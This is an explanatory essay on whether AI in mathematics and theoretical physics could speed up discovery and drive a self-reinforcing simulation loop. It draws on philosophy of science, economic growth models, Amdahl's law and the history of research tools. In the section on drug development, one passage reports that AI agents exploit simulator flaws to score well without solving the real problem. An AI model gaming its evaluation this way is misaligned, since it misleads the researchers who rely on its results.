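# Would advanced AI in mathematics and physics speed up scientific discovery and the loop of better simulation?

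## What is meant by faster discovery and by the simulation loop

Mathematics and theoretical physics advance mainly by reasoning and calculation. Mathematicians prove theorems. Theoretical physicists write equations for matter, forces and space, and work out what follows from them. When nobody can solve the equations by hand, researchers use a computer to calculate approximately how a star, a storm or a protein behaves, which is called simulation. In 2025 and 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) systems, most of them large language models, began to prove theorems and do research-level calculations themselves.

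Many researchers expect these systems to speed up science as a whole. Some also expect a loop between AI and simulation, in which better simulations suggest better ideas and those ideas improve the simulations. Both expectations are vague, and evidence for one reading of either can be irrelevant to another.

### Papers, solved problems and knowledge

"Faster science" can mean that scientists publish more papers, that they solve more problems, or that people come to know and understand more.

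Papers are the easiest of these to count and the least informative. In *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) describe a "production-progress paradox", in which the number of papers rises without a matching rise in scientific progress. Paper counts can also miss gains in quality. At a Stanford conference in May 2026, the Harvard astronomer Douglas Finkbeiner said that AI had so far given his field better papers rather than more of them, partly because researchers could try all their ideas at once (Lynch 2026, *How AI is Transforming Scientific Discovery While Keeping Humans at the Center*).

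Solved problems come closer to what most people mean by discovery. *Scientific Progress*, by the philosopher Dellsén, describes four rival accounts of scientific progress. In one of them, due to Larry Laudan, progress consists solely of solving more problems, or more important ones, by a field's own standards. Alexander Bird objects with the example of Nicole Oresme, a medieval scholar who believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. A theory explaining how the blood does this would have solved a problem by Oresme's standards but taught nobody anything. This objection matters little in mathematics, where a correct proof settles its question whatever anyone believes. It is harder to judge which mathematical problems are important, because thousands of true statements have no proof yet and most of them would interest no one.

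Bird's own view is that science progresses when knowledge accumulates, meaning beliefs that are true and that the evidence justifies. Dellsén asks for understanding instead: scientists must grasp how to explain or predict more of the world than before. Suppose statisticians establish that births outside Berlin's hospitals rise and fall with the local stork population. That is knowledge, and it would fill a paper, but it explains nothing. In the other direction, Einstein's 1905 account of Brownian motion (the jitter of small particles in a liquid) rested on a theory of heat that was still speculative, and Dellsén counts it as progress all the same. (The fourth account measures progress by how close theories come to the truth, even when all of them are strictly false.)

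Many mathematicians see understanding as the aim of their work. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medal winner, says in the IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* that "the goal of mathematical research is human understanding". On that view, much of the work could remain undone even if a machine solved every open problem.

The most useful single measure is the discovery rate, the number of significant new results a field establishes per year. It excludes papers that establish nothing. Deciding which results are significant requires judgement, so a count of solved problems only approximates the discovery rate.

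### How a simulation works and what accuracy costs

In the narrow sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) gives, a simulation is a program that explores the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model step by step. Take smoke drifting down a street in a steady wind of speed u. If c is the concentration of smoke, x the distance along the street and t the time, the model is

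∂c/∂t = −u ∂c/∂x

In words, the concentration at a point changes at a rate that depends on the wind and on how steeply the concentration varies along the street. A computer cannot hold a value for each of infinitely many points. The programmer therefore cuts the street into cells of width Δx and time into steps of length Δt, and replaces each rate of change with a difference between neighbouring values:

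new c in cell i = old c in cell i − (uΔt/Δx) × (old c in cell i − old c in cell i−1)

The program applies this rule to every cell, moves the clock forward by Δt and repeats. A program that solves a system's equations directly in this way, on a grid or a set of particles, is called a numerical solver. A weather model does the same in three dimensions, with wind, pressure, temperature and moisture in every cell.

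Smaller cells require shorter steps. If the wind carries smoke across more than one cell in a single step, the rule above cannot account for the movement, and the errors grow until the output is nonsense. So uΔt must not exceed Δx.

This is why accuracy takes so much computation. Halving the grid spacing in three dimensions gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as many cells. Halving the time step to match doubles the number of steps, so the job takes 16 times the work. In general, the work grows as the fourth power of the refinement. A computer or algorithm that is 1,000 times faster therefore allows a grid only about 5.6 times finer, the fourth root of 1,000. A model with cells 10 kilometres across could go down to roughly 1.8 kilometres. The gain is smaller for some problems. For heat spreading through a solid, simple solvers must cut the time step to a quarter whenever the spacing halves, so each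 halving takes 32 times the work, and the same 1,000-fold speed-up allows a grid only about 4 times finer.

Mathematics can improve this trade-off between work and accuracy. In the smoke rule, the error shrinks in proportion to the spacing, so 16 times the work only halves it. In a fourth-order scheme, the error shrinks as the fourth power of the spacing, so the same extra work cuts it 16-fold, provided the solution is smooth. A better way to discretise an equation can therefore improve accuracy more than a much bigger computer would.

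Researchers can also use a speed-up to do more runs instead of finer ones, and the number of runs grows in proportion to the speed-up. Samudra is a learned simulator of the ocean, meaning a neural network trained on a conventional model's output to predict the result with less computation. It simulates 1,000 years a day on one graphics chip, compared with 12 for earlier models, according to Lynch. That allows about 83 times as many "what if" experiments a day. In a conventional solver, the same speed-up would allow a grid about three times finer.

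Some processes are smaller than a grid cell, however fine the grid. For example, a single cloud can fit inside one cell of a climate model. Modellers replace such processes with simpler formulas, a technique called sub-grid modelling. They tune some of the numbers in these formulas because theory does not determine them.

Engineers and climate scientists check a finished simulation in two ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual definitions. Verification checks that the program solved the equations correctly, mainly by refining the grid repeatedly to see whether the answer converges. Validation checks that the equations describe the real system well enough for the purpose, mostly by comparing output with observations. The philosopher Eric Winsberg doubts that the two can be separated so cleanly, since modellers often choose equations because they are practical to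 compute, and sometimes choose them so that one error cancels another. The distinction still matters for speed. Cheaper computing helps with verification by making finer grids affordable, but it doesn't help with validation where observations are scarce, and that scarcity is often why researchers use simulation.

### The simulation loop and the outer loop

The simulation loop is the proposed cycle in which simulations yield ideas that lead to better simulations. AI could be used at every step.

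1. Someone has an idea, such as a possible mechanism or a guess at what drives a process. Language models can propose these in bulk. "Hypotheses are going to be cheap", the particle physicist Benjamin Nachman told the Stanford conference, and there will be "billions of these".
2. The idea becomes equations, and the equations become an algorithm. In 2026 the physicist Nathaniel Craig used OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra at this step, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *困扰物理学界50多年的难题，科学家靠GPT-6 Astra给出新方案* (2026). The Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and forces apart from gravity, has no complete definition that works when its forces are strong, as they are inside a proton. Craig had an approach to defining it on a grid but could not show that it covered every necessary case. Astra led the work on the proof. The result is a candidate definition, and if it holds up, physicists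 may be able to simulate interactions that they cannot now compute.
3. The computer runs the simulation. A learned simulator can replace the whole numerical solver, or a neural network can replace only the sub-grid formulas.
4. The output contains a prediction to test, or a surprise. Neural networks can search it for anomalies. They can also work backwards from an observation to the settings of the simulator that best explain it, even where the usual statistical formulas are impossible to compute.
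5. Someone turns the surprise into a new idea, and the cycle begins again. AI has shown least here. The sociologist James Evans argued at Stanford that AI mostly fills gaps from patterns it has already seen, while people make creative leaps when something violates their expectations.

Some research groups already run a small version of the loop. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)*, a paper from a US National Science Foundation workshop, Ferguson, LaFleur, Ruthotto and colleagues (2025) describe researchers alternating between simulating a system and training a model on the output. The trained model can identify the few variables that govern the system's behaviour, which helps the researchers understand that behaviour as well as compute it.

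How far the loop can run without new experiments depends on how simulations can surprise researchers. Mary Morgan, a philosopher of science, argued that simulations cannot surprise researchers in the way experiments can. Emily Parke replied that they often do, since nobody can foresee everything that a set of equations implies and few modellers wrote all of their own code. They can both be right, because researchers can discover unforeseen consequences of equations by simulating them but need measurements to discover that the equations are wrong. The loop can therefore run as fast as computing allows where physicists already trust the equations, as they do for most fluid flow, but it has to wait for experiments where the equations are in doubt. Even when the loop works, progress need not accelerate. It continues but slows down if each cycle brings a smaller improvement than the last.

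A slower cycle, the outer loop, runs around this one, in which science improves the computers and AI that science then uses. The oldest example is quantum mechanics, which, as Ferguson and colleagues recall, began as curiosity about atoms and led to the transistor and so to modern computing. Engineers now simulate a chip's circuits before it is manufactured. AI has also begun to contribute directly. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and refines algorithms, has made Google's computing infrastructure more efficient. Software changes like these can take effect within days, but new chips take years because they have to be designed and manufactured first.

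### Why mathematics and theoretical physics might speed up first

In experimental science, automated "AI scientists" still have to mix reagents, grow cells and cope with noisy data. Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, a comment in *Nature*, that mathematics and theoretical physics face far fewer of these bottlenecks. In these fields, an "experiment" is a calculation, which is cheap and fast, and the data, such as lists of prime numbers, are clean and plentiful. Many results can also be checked with a formal proof, in which a program such as Lean verifies every step. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, found a subtle gap in one of his own published arguments this way.

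Burtsev and colleagues divide research into four overlapping phases, and their case for AI is strongest in solving problems and verifying the answers. They saw substantial progress in formalising ideas, though this still needed human labour. AI could also propose conjectures, but most were trivial, already known or false, and people had to pick out the good ones. One good conjecture came from 2022, when researchers using AI to study elliptic curves (a central object of number theory) noticed wave-like bands in the data, which they named murmurations after flocks of starlings. People still did almost all the work of deciding which questions deserve an answer. If this division holds, AI will increase the number of solved problems first and improve understanding later, or by less.

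The comment appeared in June 2026, and its account of what AI can solve is already out of date. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In October it released more than 700 AI-written mathematics papers, which by its own count resolve over 300 important open problems. Both events are described in *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), on the Chinese site 虎嗅网. In November a mathematician at Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics, and a computer has checked the proof's roughly 17 million lines. In theoretical physics, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished research problems at an average cost below $3, according to Raju's *TheoPhysEval* (2026); a leading specialist would need up to a day for a typical one. Physicists now use such models to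 do long calculations, search the literature and find mistakes in their old papers. But AI has not yet produced a major discovery in physics that physicists recognise as its own, and Raju notes the "current lack of agent-led breakthroughs" despite the near-perfect score.

Part of the explanation may be that theories in physics have to be tested by experiment. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, adds that the deepest questions in physics are so open that it is unclear how quickly AI can help with them. Unlike a benchmark problem, the search for a theory of quantum gravity doesn't come with fixed terms or an answer that someone can check.

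Even if the speed-up began in a few fields, it could spread to others. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the science programme at Google DeepMind, makes the best-known argument for this in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026). He describes choosing "root node" problems, which are foundational bottlenecks whose solution would lead to many later discoveries, and taking on only those that scientists do not expect to solve by traditional methods within a decade. The model case is protein structure, where finding the shape of one protein in the laboratory could take years and hundreds of thousands of dollars. DeepMind's AlphaFold has now predicted more than 200 million shapes, and over three million researchers have used its database. If AI keeps solving problems of this kind, a modest number of solutions could speed up a great deal of science.

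The argument depends on what was holding up the later discoveries. Kohli's second example, a system called GNoME, proposed 2.2 million new materials and predicted that 380,000 of them would be stable. Kohli equates this with 800 years of progress, but grants that laboratories must still make and test the promising candidates. The bottleneck has moved from prediction to synthesis. A famous problem is also not necessarily a root node. OpenAI's 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the nuclear forces, mostly confirmed what physicists had long assumed, as 虎嗅网 reports in *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026). Because they had worked from that assumption for decades, the lack of a proof was not holding up their research.

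## What economic theory says about acceleration and bottlenecks

AI often speeds up one step of research but not the others, as when GNoME proposed materials far faster than laboratories could make them. Economists have studied such problems since the 1990s, because new ideas are the main source of long-run growth in their models. They can calculate how much a given AI capability would speed up research and under what conditions the speed-up would last, but they cannot predict how capable AI will become.

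### The idea production function

Most of these models build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. It relates the flow of new ideas to the number of people looking for them and to the ideas they start from:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

A is the stock of ideas. Economists measure it by what the ideas achieve, such as how many transistors fit on a chip. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast the stock grows, and it is the term closest to the discovery rate. L is research effort, usually the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the scale.

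The exponent λ describes crowding. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of ideas they find. If λ is 0.5, doubling it produces only 41% more ideas, because many researchers pursue the same results. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for new ideas. It is positive when old discoveries help with new ones, as calculus helped physicists, and negative when researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

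Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δ L^λ / A^β, where β = 1 − φ

If β is positive, each further percent of growth takes more effort than the last. A fixed number of researchers would go on making discoveries, but percentage growth would slow every year. Steady growth then requires ever more researchers. If their number grows at rate n, the growth rate settles at λn/β.

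### How fast ideas are getting harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, estimated how quickly the research effort needed to sustain growth rises by measuring research productivity, which is the growth rate divided by research effort. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. That pace held for more than four decades from the early 1970s, but by the end each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start. Research productivity in chips therefore fell by about 7% a year. They counted researchers by dividing companies' research spending by the wage of a skilled worker.

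They made the same calculation for the whole US economy, taking A to be total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and machinery. Research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s while growth slowed. Research productivity fell by a factor of 41, halving roughly every 13 years.

β is only about 0.2 for chips, whose density rose about two-million-fold while research effort rose 18-fold, and about 3 for the whole economy. If λ is 1 and AI permanently multiplied research effort by ten, growth in both cases would jump tenfold and then drift back to its old rate as the remaining problems got harder. The level of technology would by then be 10^(1/β) times what it would have been without AI. That is 100,000 times for a technology like chips and only about twice for the economy.

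*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) lists the main objections to these measurements: ideas may be getting easier to produce, the measurements may be flawed, or technologies may have become less disruptive while research stayed as efficient as before. Other economists have criticised these explanations. Guzey points out that the main contribution of Bloom and colleagues' paper comes from three case studies in narrow areas of research. Bloom and colleagues have replied to this critique.

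If a team increases a program's speed by the same absolute amount every year, the percentage growth in speed falls, and so does the team's research productivity on this measure, even though the team discovers as much as before. Nobody has a measure of A for pure mathematics, so a claim that ideas in number theory are getting harder to find at a particular rate would be a guess.

### When the simulation loop compounds

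The same mathematics applies to the simulation loop. Let S be the quality of simulation, for example the speed at which a solver reaches a given accuracy. If better simulations yield ideas that improve simulation, then

dS/dt = c S^φ

where c sets the initial pace, and φ now covers the whole loop, from simulation to idea and back. The outcome depends on whether φ is below, equal to or above 1.

When φ is below 1, S keeps growing but its percentage growth rate falls. With φ = 0.5, for instance, S eventually grows as the square of time, so each year's gain is larger than the last but smaller as a percentage of S. When φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and S doubles at regular intervals. When φ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and S would reach infinity in a finite time. No real system does that, so something outside the equation, such as the supply of chips,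 has to limit growth before then.

The table starts every loop at S = 1 with growth of 10% a year.

| φ | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4 | 12 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 148 |
| 2 | 2 | infinite | – | – |

After five years, the loops are hard to tell apart. A burst of funding could easily explain the difference between 1.6 and 2, so a few years of fast progress in simulation is weak evidence that the loop compounds.

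Measuring progress by resolution instead of speed changes φ but not whether the loop compounds or fades. In three dimensions, resolution grows only as the fourth root of speed, as in the earlier grid-spacing example. If speed follows the equation with exponent φ, resolution follows it with exponent 4φ − 3. When φ is 1, the resolution exponent is also 1, so resolution compounds too, at a quarter of the rate. When φ is 0.8, the resolution exponent is 0.2, so a loop that fades slowly in speed fades much faster in resolution.

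Who does the research has a more important influence on φ. With a fixed number of researchers, chip density would have followed this equation with φ = 0.8, and growth would have faded. If AI systems do all the research, and their number rises in proportion to the density of the chips they run on, then L grows along with A and the exponent rises from 0.8 to 0.8 + λ. The loop then compounds if λ exceeds 0.2. In general, a loop that supplies its own researchers compounds if λ is greater than β. Chips could meet that condition, but the economy as a whole could not, because its β is about 3 and λ is at most 1.

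Faster solvers alone are therefore not enough to make the simulation loop compound. If people still have to supply the ideas, their number limits the loop, and φ is likely to stay below 1. The loop could compound if AI systems supply the ideas and better simulation makes more or better AI systems possible. The second condition is doubtful, because most improvements in simulating oceans or proteins do nothing for AI.

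A simpler version counts turns of the loop. Let the first turn bring some gain, and let each later turn bring a fraction r of the gain before it. The total, as a multiple of the first gain, is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

If the first turn extends useful weather forecasts by one day and r is 0.5, all the turns together extend them by two days. If r is 0.9, the total is ten days. Small differences in r matter a great deal when r is close to 1, so raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total to twenty days. If r is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

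How long each turn takes also matters. With r = 0.5, two turns deliver three quarters of the loop's total gain. With r = 0.9, it takes seven turns to get about half. If each turn has to wait five years for new satellite measurements, getting to that point takes 35 years.

A loop with r below 1 approaches a ceiling, whereas one with φ below 1 keeps growing, but ever more slowly. Some simulation work has such a ceiling. For example, a learned simulator trained only on a solver's output lacks the information to correct errors in the solver's equations.

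### The bottleneck calculation

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 60 go on calculation and 40 on everything else, such as choosing the problem, collecting data and writing up. AI makes the calculation 100 times faster. It now takes 0.6 days, but the other 40 days remain, so the project takes 40.6 days and runs about 2.5 times faster. If calculation takes up 90 of the 100 days, the project shrinks to 10.9 days, about 9 times faster. Computer engineers call the general formula Amdahl's law. If a step takes up a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, then

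overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Making the calculation even faster adds almost nothing. If the calculation in the first project became instantaneous, the overall speed-up would rise only from 2.46 to 2.5. Halving the other 40 days instead would raise it to almost 5.

AI can also add work. Castellacci and colleagues draw on a model by Grafström in which AI takes over some academic tasks but creates new ones, such as verifying its output. If checking the AI's calculation took ten days, the first project would run only about twice as fast.

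The estimate is too pessimistic in some ways. It treats the 40 days as time nobody can use for anything else. But a group waiting for a telescope can work on other projects, and so finish far more than 2.5 times as many a year, although each still takes 40 days. The estimate also assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. When calculation becomes faster, they may do much more of it, for example by simulating 1,000 designs and building only the best one.

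### Research tasks that resist automation

The main issue in economic models of AI is how far researchers can change the mix of tasks. In Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, research consists of many tasks, and doing more of one can only partly make up for a shortage of another. Economists call such tasks weak links. In one version of the model, with two equally important tasks, research output is the harmonic mean of the two tasks' outputs. If both tasks have an output of 1, research output is 1. If AI raises one of them to 100, research output rises only to 1.98.

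The long-run effect depends on how automation proceeds. If AI takes over a batch of tasks and stops, research speeds up for a while and then returns to its old growth rate, as it would after a one-off increase in the number of researchers. If AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, growth is permanently higher, because a fixed number of people can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If AI takes over every task, growth can accelerate without limit, though Aghion and colleagues require φ to be above 0 in the idea production function for this to happen, which is equivalent to λ exceeding β when λ equals 1.

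Runaway growth does not always require full automation. If people can replace one task with another more easily, so that a 1% change in relative cost shifts the mix of tasks by 1%, it can happen with only half of all tasks automated. (The original proof of this case contained a wrong step, which the economist Philip Trammell pointed out and repaired. In an annotated copy, Charles Jones also links to a proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.)

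Aghion and colleagues doubt that such growth would occur even if AI did all the work. One reason is that the easy discoveries may be gone. AI might be better at finding discoveries, but it would not change which ones are left to find. Another reason is that physical laws limit how far some technologies can improve. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, but the laws of thermodynamics leave power plants little room for improvement. Such physical limits matter little in pure mathematics. Aghion and colleagues grant that AI may escape one limit on human researchers, who need ever longer to learn what their predecessors found out.

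Benjamin Jones, one of the three, has since turned the argument into a formula for single research fields. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Economists measure the strength of bottlenecks by the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 if every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions and rises as tasks become easier to substitute for one another. The next table applies the formula to the earlier example. A laboratory has a fixed budget, and machines become 100 times more cost-effective than people at 60% or 90% of its tasks.

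| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up if machines do 60% of tasks | Speed-up if machines do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 2.5 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 4.7 | 28 |
| 1 | 16 | 63 |

The top row shows Amdahl's law. The rows below it show how much the answer depends on the elasticity, which nobody has measured for most sciences. With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely good machines would speed up the work only 6.25 times if they did 60% of the tasks, and 100 times if they did 90%. With an elasticity of 1, the speed-up has no limit.

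Benjamin Jones also derives a rule of thumb that when machines become slightly better, progress speeds up in proportion to their share of research spending. If machines account for 20% of a laboratory's budget, making them 10% better speeds up its progress by about 2%. As long as bottlenecks matter, this share falls as machines improve, because the laboratory spends more of its money on whatever is still slow. In the middle row, with 60% of tasks automated, the machines' share falls to 13%.

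### Whether computing can replace scientists

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) give an earlier and more optimistic estimate in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, using data about AI research itself. They start from the fact that a country can build computers much faster than it can raise and train scientists. If research comes to depend more on computing, investment can speed it up, and the resulting growth pays for more investment.

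One study used 151 image-recognition systems published between 2012 and 2021 to estimate how much computing power and researchers' skill each contributed to progress in AI. It estimated the skill of each team from its members' publication records. The results imply that a research organisation using deep learning (the training of large neural networks) should spend 29% to 44% of its budget on computing. In most American science and engineering, equipment takes up 3% to 20% of the budget. If all research moved to the higher level, US productivity would grow by 2.1% to 2.4% a year, compared with an average of 1.2% since 1948.

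To reach their result, Besiroglu and colleagues assume that other sciences resemble image recognition. Even within image recognition, the data on classifying whole images imply productivity growth of at most 1.8%, while the data on locating objects within images imply at least 3.1%. Both tasks also have plenty of labelled data and need no laboratory. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that computing may help less where data are scarce, but they say that the same methods and similar scaling patterns appear in many fields.

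They also assume an elasticity of 1 between computing and scientists, the bottom row of the table. They tested this and found values close to 1. But the test covers only projects whose experiments run entirely on a computer, so the result may not hold for a chemistry laboratory.

*The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (Manso, Fu and Thompson, 2026) provides a larger body of evidence on whether AI makes research depend more on computing. It collects 2,507 direct comparisons between AI and older methods from papers in 27 disciplines. On average, AI needed about 10 times as much computation as the traditional statistics it replaced, which is consistent with that idea, but about 614 times less than the scientific computing it replaced, a category that includes simulation. In simulation, then, AI reduces the computation needed for each result, so total spending on computing rises only if researchers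 want vastly more results. They may well want that many, but spending would then rise through a different mechanism from the one Besiroglu and colleagues measured.

### A century of progress in a decade

Benjamin Jones designed his model partly to answer a question from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed to study the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task when other things, such as slow experiments or missing data, also limit it. He considered these limits serious but still expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

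That forecast rests on Amodei's view that much progress comes from a small number of discoveries, such as new measuring techniques or gene editing, that make later work easier. Talented people make these discoveries, often with modest resources, so more talent should produce more of them. If that is right, intelligence can remove bottlenecks as well as be limited by them. For example, better techniques have cut the cost of genome sequencing by several orders of magnitude.

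In drug development, by contrast, costs have risen. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) note in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that the cost of developing an approved drug has doubled about every nine years after inflation, despite decades of progress in computational drug design. One estimate is $2.6 billion, much of it for clinical trials, which need human volunteers and take years. The researchers expect the cost of generating hypotheses to approach zero, but the cost of testing them in the physical world to stay high unless someone invests heavily in laboratories.

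Simulation can only partly relieve this bottleneck. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using it to filter out bad hypotheses before anyone pays for an experiment, but they warn against using it to replace experiments. AI agents are good at finding flaws in a simulator that let them score well without solving the real problem, so a simulation loop without experiments could produce ideas that work only inside the simulator.

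In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and they estimate that the total amount of thinking AI systems do grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does as much research as people, total research effort would start to grow at AI's pace.

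We can test this argument with the idea production function. At 1.2% a year, a century of progress multiplies productivity by about 3.3. To fit that into a decade, productivity has to grow ten times as fast throughout. But with β = 3, research productivity falls by a factor of 3.3³, or about 36, over that decade. Research effort would therefore have to reach about 360 times today's level by the end of the decade, which means growing by 80% a year. Human research effort has never grown nearly that fast, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI research effort to grow much faster. So even if ideas get harder to find as fast as Bloom and colleagues estimate, that would not be enough to defeat the argument.

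Bottlenecks are a bigger obstacle to achieving a century of progress in a decade. In Benjamin Jones's formula with fixed proportions and a fixed budget, a 360-fold increase requires AI to do 99.7% of all research tasks, however good it is at them. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, about 95% is enough. In these models, AI must therefore take over nearly all research, including most of the physical work. Without large numbers of capable robots, such a speedup is much more plausible in mathematics than in medicine.

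### The dispute over weak links in 2026

The newest model in this line applies weak links to the whole economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) used US data to estimate how much automation has contributed to growth so far. They put it at about half, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists. For any given task, the productivity of machines has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people. In Jones and Tonetti's account, automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.

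Their simulations of the future put output 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100, according to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026). In their fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) argues that this is still too slow and predicts at least 30%, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than the model allows. The range depends more on how soon machines take over the remaining tasks, which both sides have to assume, than on the mathematics.

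Charles Jones's main argument for slow change is the history of computing. He notes that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but "you and I are not 100 million times more productive" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026). In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones explains that computers can invert a matrix (a basic step in solving equations) very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of such weak links.

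The history of computing shows that a huge improvement in one task can leave the whole process almost unchanged, but it is weaker evidence about AI because it cannot show how many tasks AI will leave to people. Earlier computers left the choice of hypothesis entirely to people, whereas language models already propose many hypotheses. If they also learn to choose well among them, that choice will no longer be the weak link, as it is in Jones's example, and the next weak link will probably be experiments.

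### More output without more progress

Everything so far assumes that more research effort produces more discoveries, if only slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan question this with their production-progress paradox. As Castellacci and colleagues summarise it, the number of publications has grown by orders of magnitude over the past century while measures of breakthroughs and disruption have stayed flat. AI makes papers easier to produce but does not remove whatever is holding back progress, so it is likely to widen the gap between publications and progress.

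The argument depends on the accuracy of those measures, many of which rely on how scientists cite one another and may miss real advances. It also assumes that AI doesn't ease the underlying bottlenecks. Castellacci and colleagues suggest it might, because AI could help researchers search a literature that has become too large to read and could let small teams do work that used to need large ones. They conclude that the gains for individual researchers are well established, but that an acceleration of science as a whole is not.

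In the idea production function, a low λ means that extra researchers mostly repeat one another, so effort can rise without much progress. AI systems doing research could be especially prone to this. Castellacci and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Song and others, which found that the errors of leading models from four companies had correlations above 0.8 in chemistry and physics. Song and others attribute this to overlapping training data. A million copies of such models would be far from equivalent to a million independent researchers, because they would tend to fail on the same problems. In mathematics, formal proof checking would catch their shared mistakes, but it would not supply ideas they had all missed.

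## How earlier research tools changed the pace of science

When a tool makes one step of research easier, how much the whole field speeds up depends on how well researchers can rearrange the rest of their work. Economists have to make an assumption about this in their models, but earlier tools provide some evidence. Laboratories and universities acquired new instruments, e-mail and protein-prediction software at known dates, so historians and economists can study what users did next.

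### Tools and theories as sources of discovery

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn described science as advancing through changes of concept, such as the move from Newton's physics to Einstein's. The historian Peter Galison gave instruments a much larger role in *Image and Logic*, his history of particle physics. In *History of science. Is science mostly driven by ideas or by tools?* (2012), the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that tools drive revolutions at least as much as ideas do. He counted about twenty revolutions driven by tools in the past 500 years, such as the one driven by Galileo's telescope, and seven driven by concepts. He included Freud's among the seven, which suggests how much such a list depends on who compiles it.

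According to *An excerpt from a Freeman Dyson talk*, scientific revolutions driven by new concepts explain old things in new ways, while those driven by new tools turn up new things that need explaining. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar added in Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology* that tools matter most where systems are too complicated for theory. Physicists have derived a great deal from a few equations, but chemists learned the shapes of molecules mainly by measuring them with X-rays and magnetic resonance. If Jogalekar is right, AI that only makes theorising faster should help physics more than chemistry or biology.

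Alexander Krauss, of the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council, has tried to replace such lists with counts. *Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss, 2024) covers 761 major discoveries, of which 533 won Nobel Prizes between 1901 and 2022 and the other 228 come from seven books that list the hundred greatest scientists or discoveries. Krauss recorded the methods in the main publication for each discovery. A quarter of the discoveries since 1900 lacked an observation, an experiment or a tested hypothesis, but all 761 used a "sophisticated" method or instrument.

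That result is weaker than it sounds because Krauss counts statistics and mathematics as sophisticated methods. Roger Penrose's 1965 proof about black holes therefore qualifies, although Penrose used no instrument. Nearly every discovery in modern physics would probably qualify too. The sample also contains only major discoveries. Ordinary papers use microscopes and statistics too, so the count cannot show that a new tool makes a major discovery more likely.

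Krauss (2025), in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, makes the bolder claim that how fast scientists create tools mainly determines how fast new fields open. As evidence, Krauss traces each of more than 350 fields to a new method or tool. But about a quarter of these fields, such as laser physics and X-ray crystallography, are the study or use of the tool itself, so the claim is true of them by definition.

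The timing of discoveries is better evidence. In *Predictable serendipity* (2026), Krauss finds that discoveries scientists attribute to luck came soon after a new tool, as the discovery of X-rays followed the discharge tube. Other researchers with the same tool could have made them. If so, the date of each discovery depended more on when the tool arrived than on any one person's insight.

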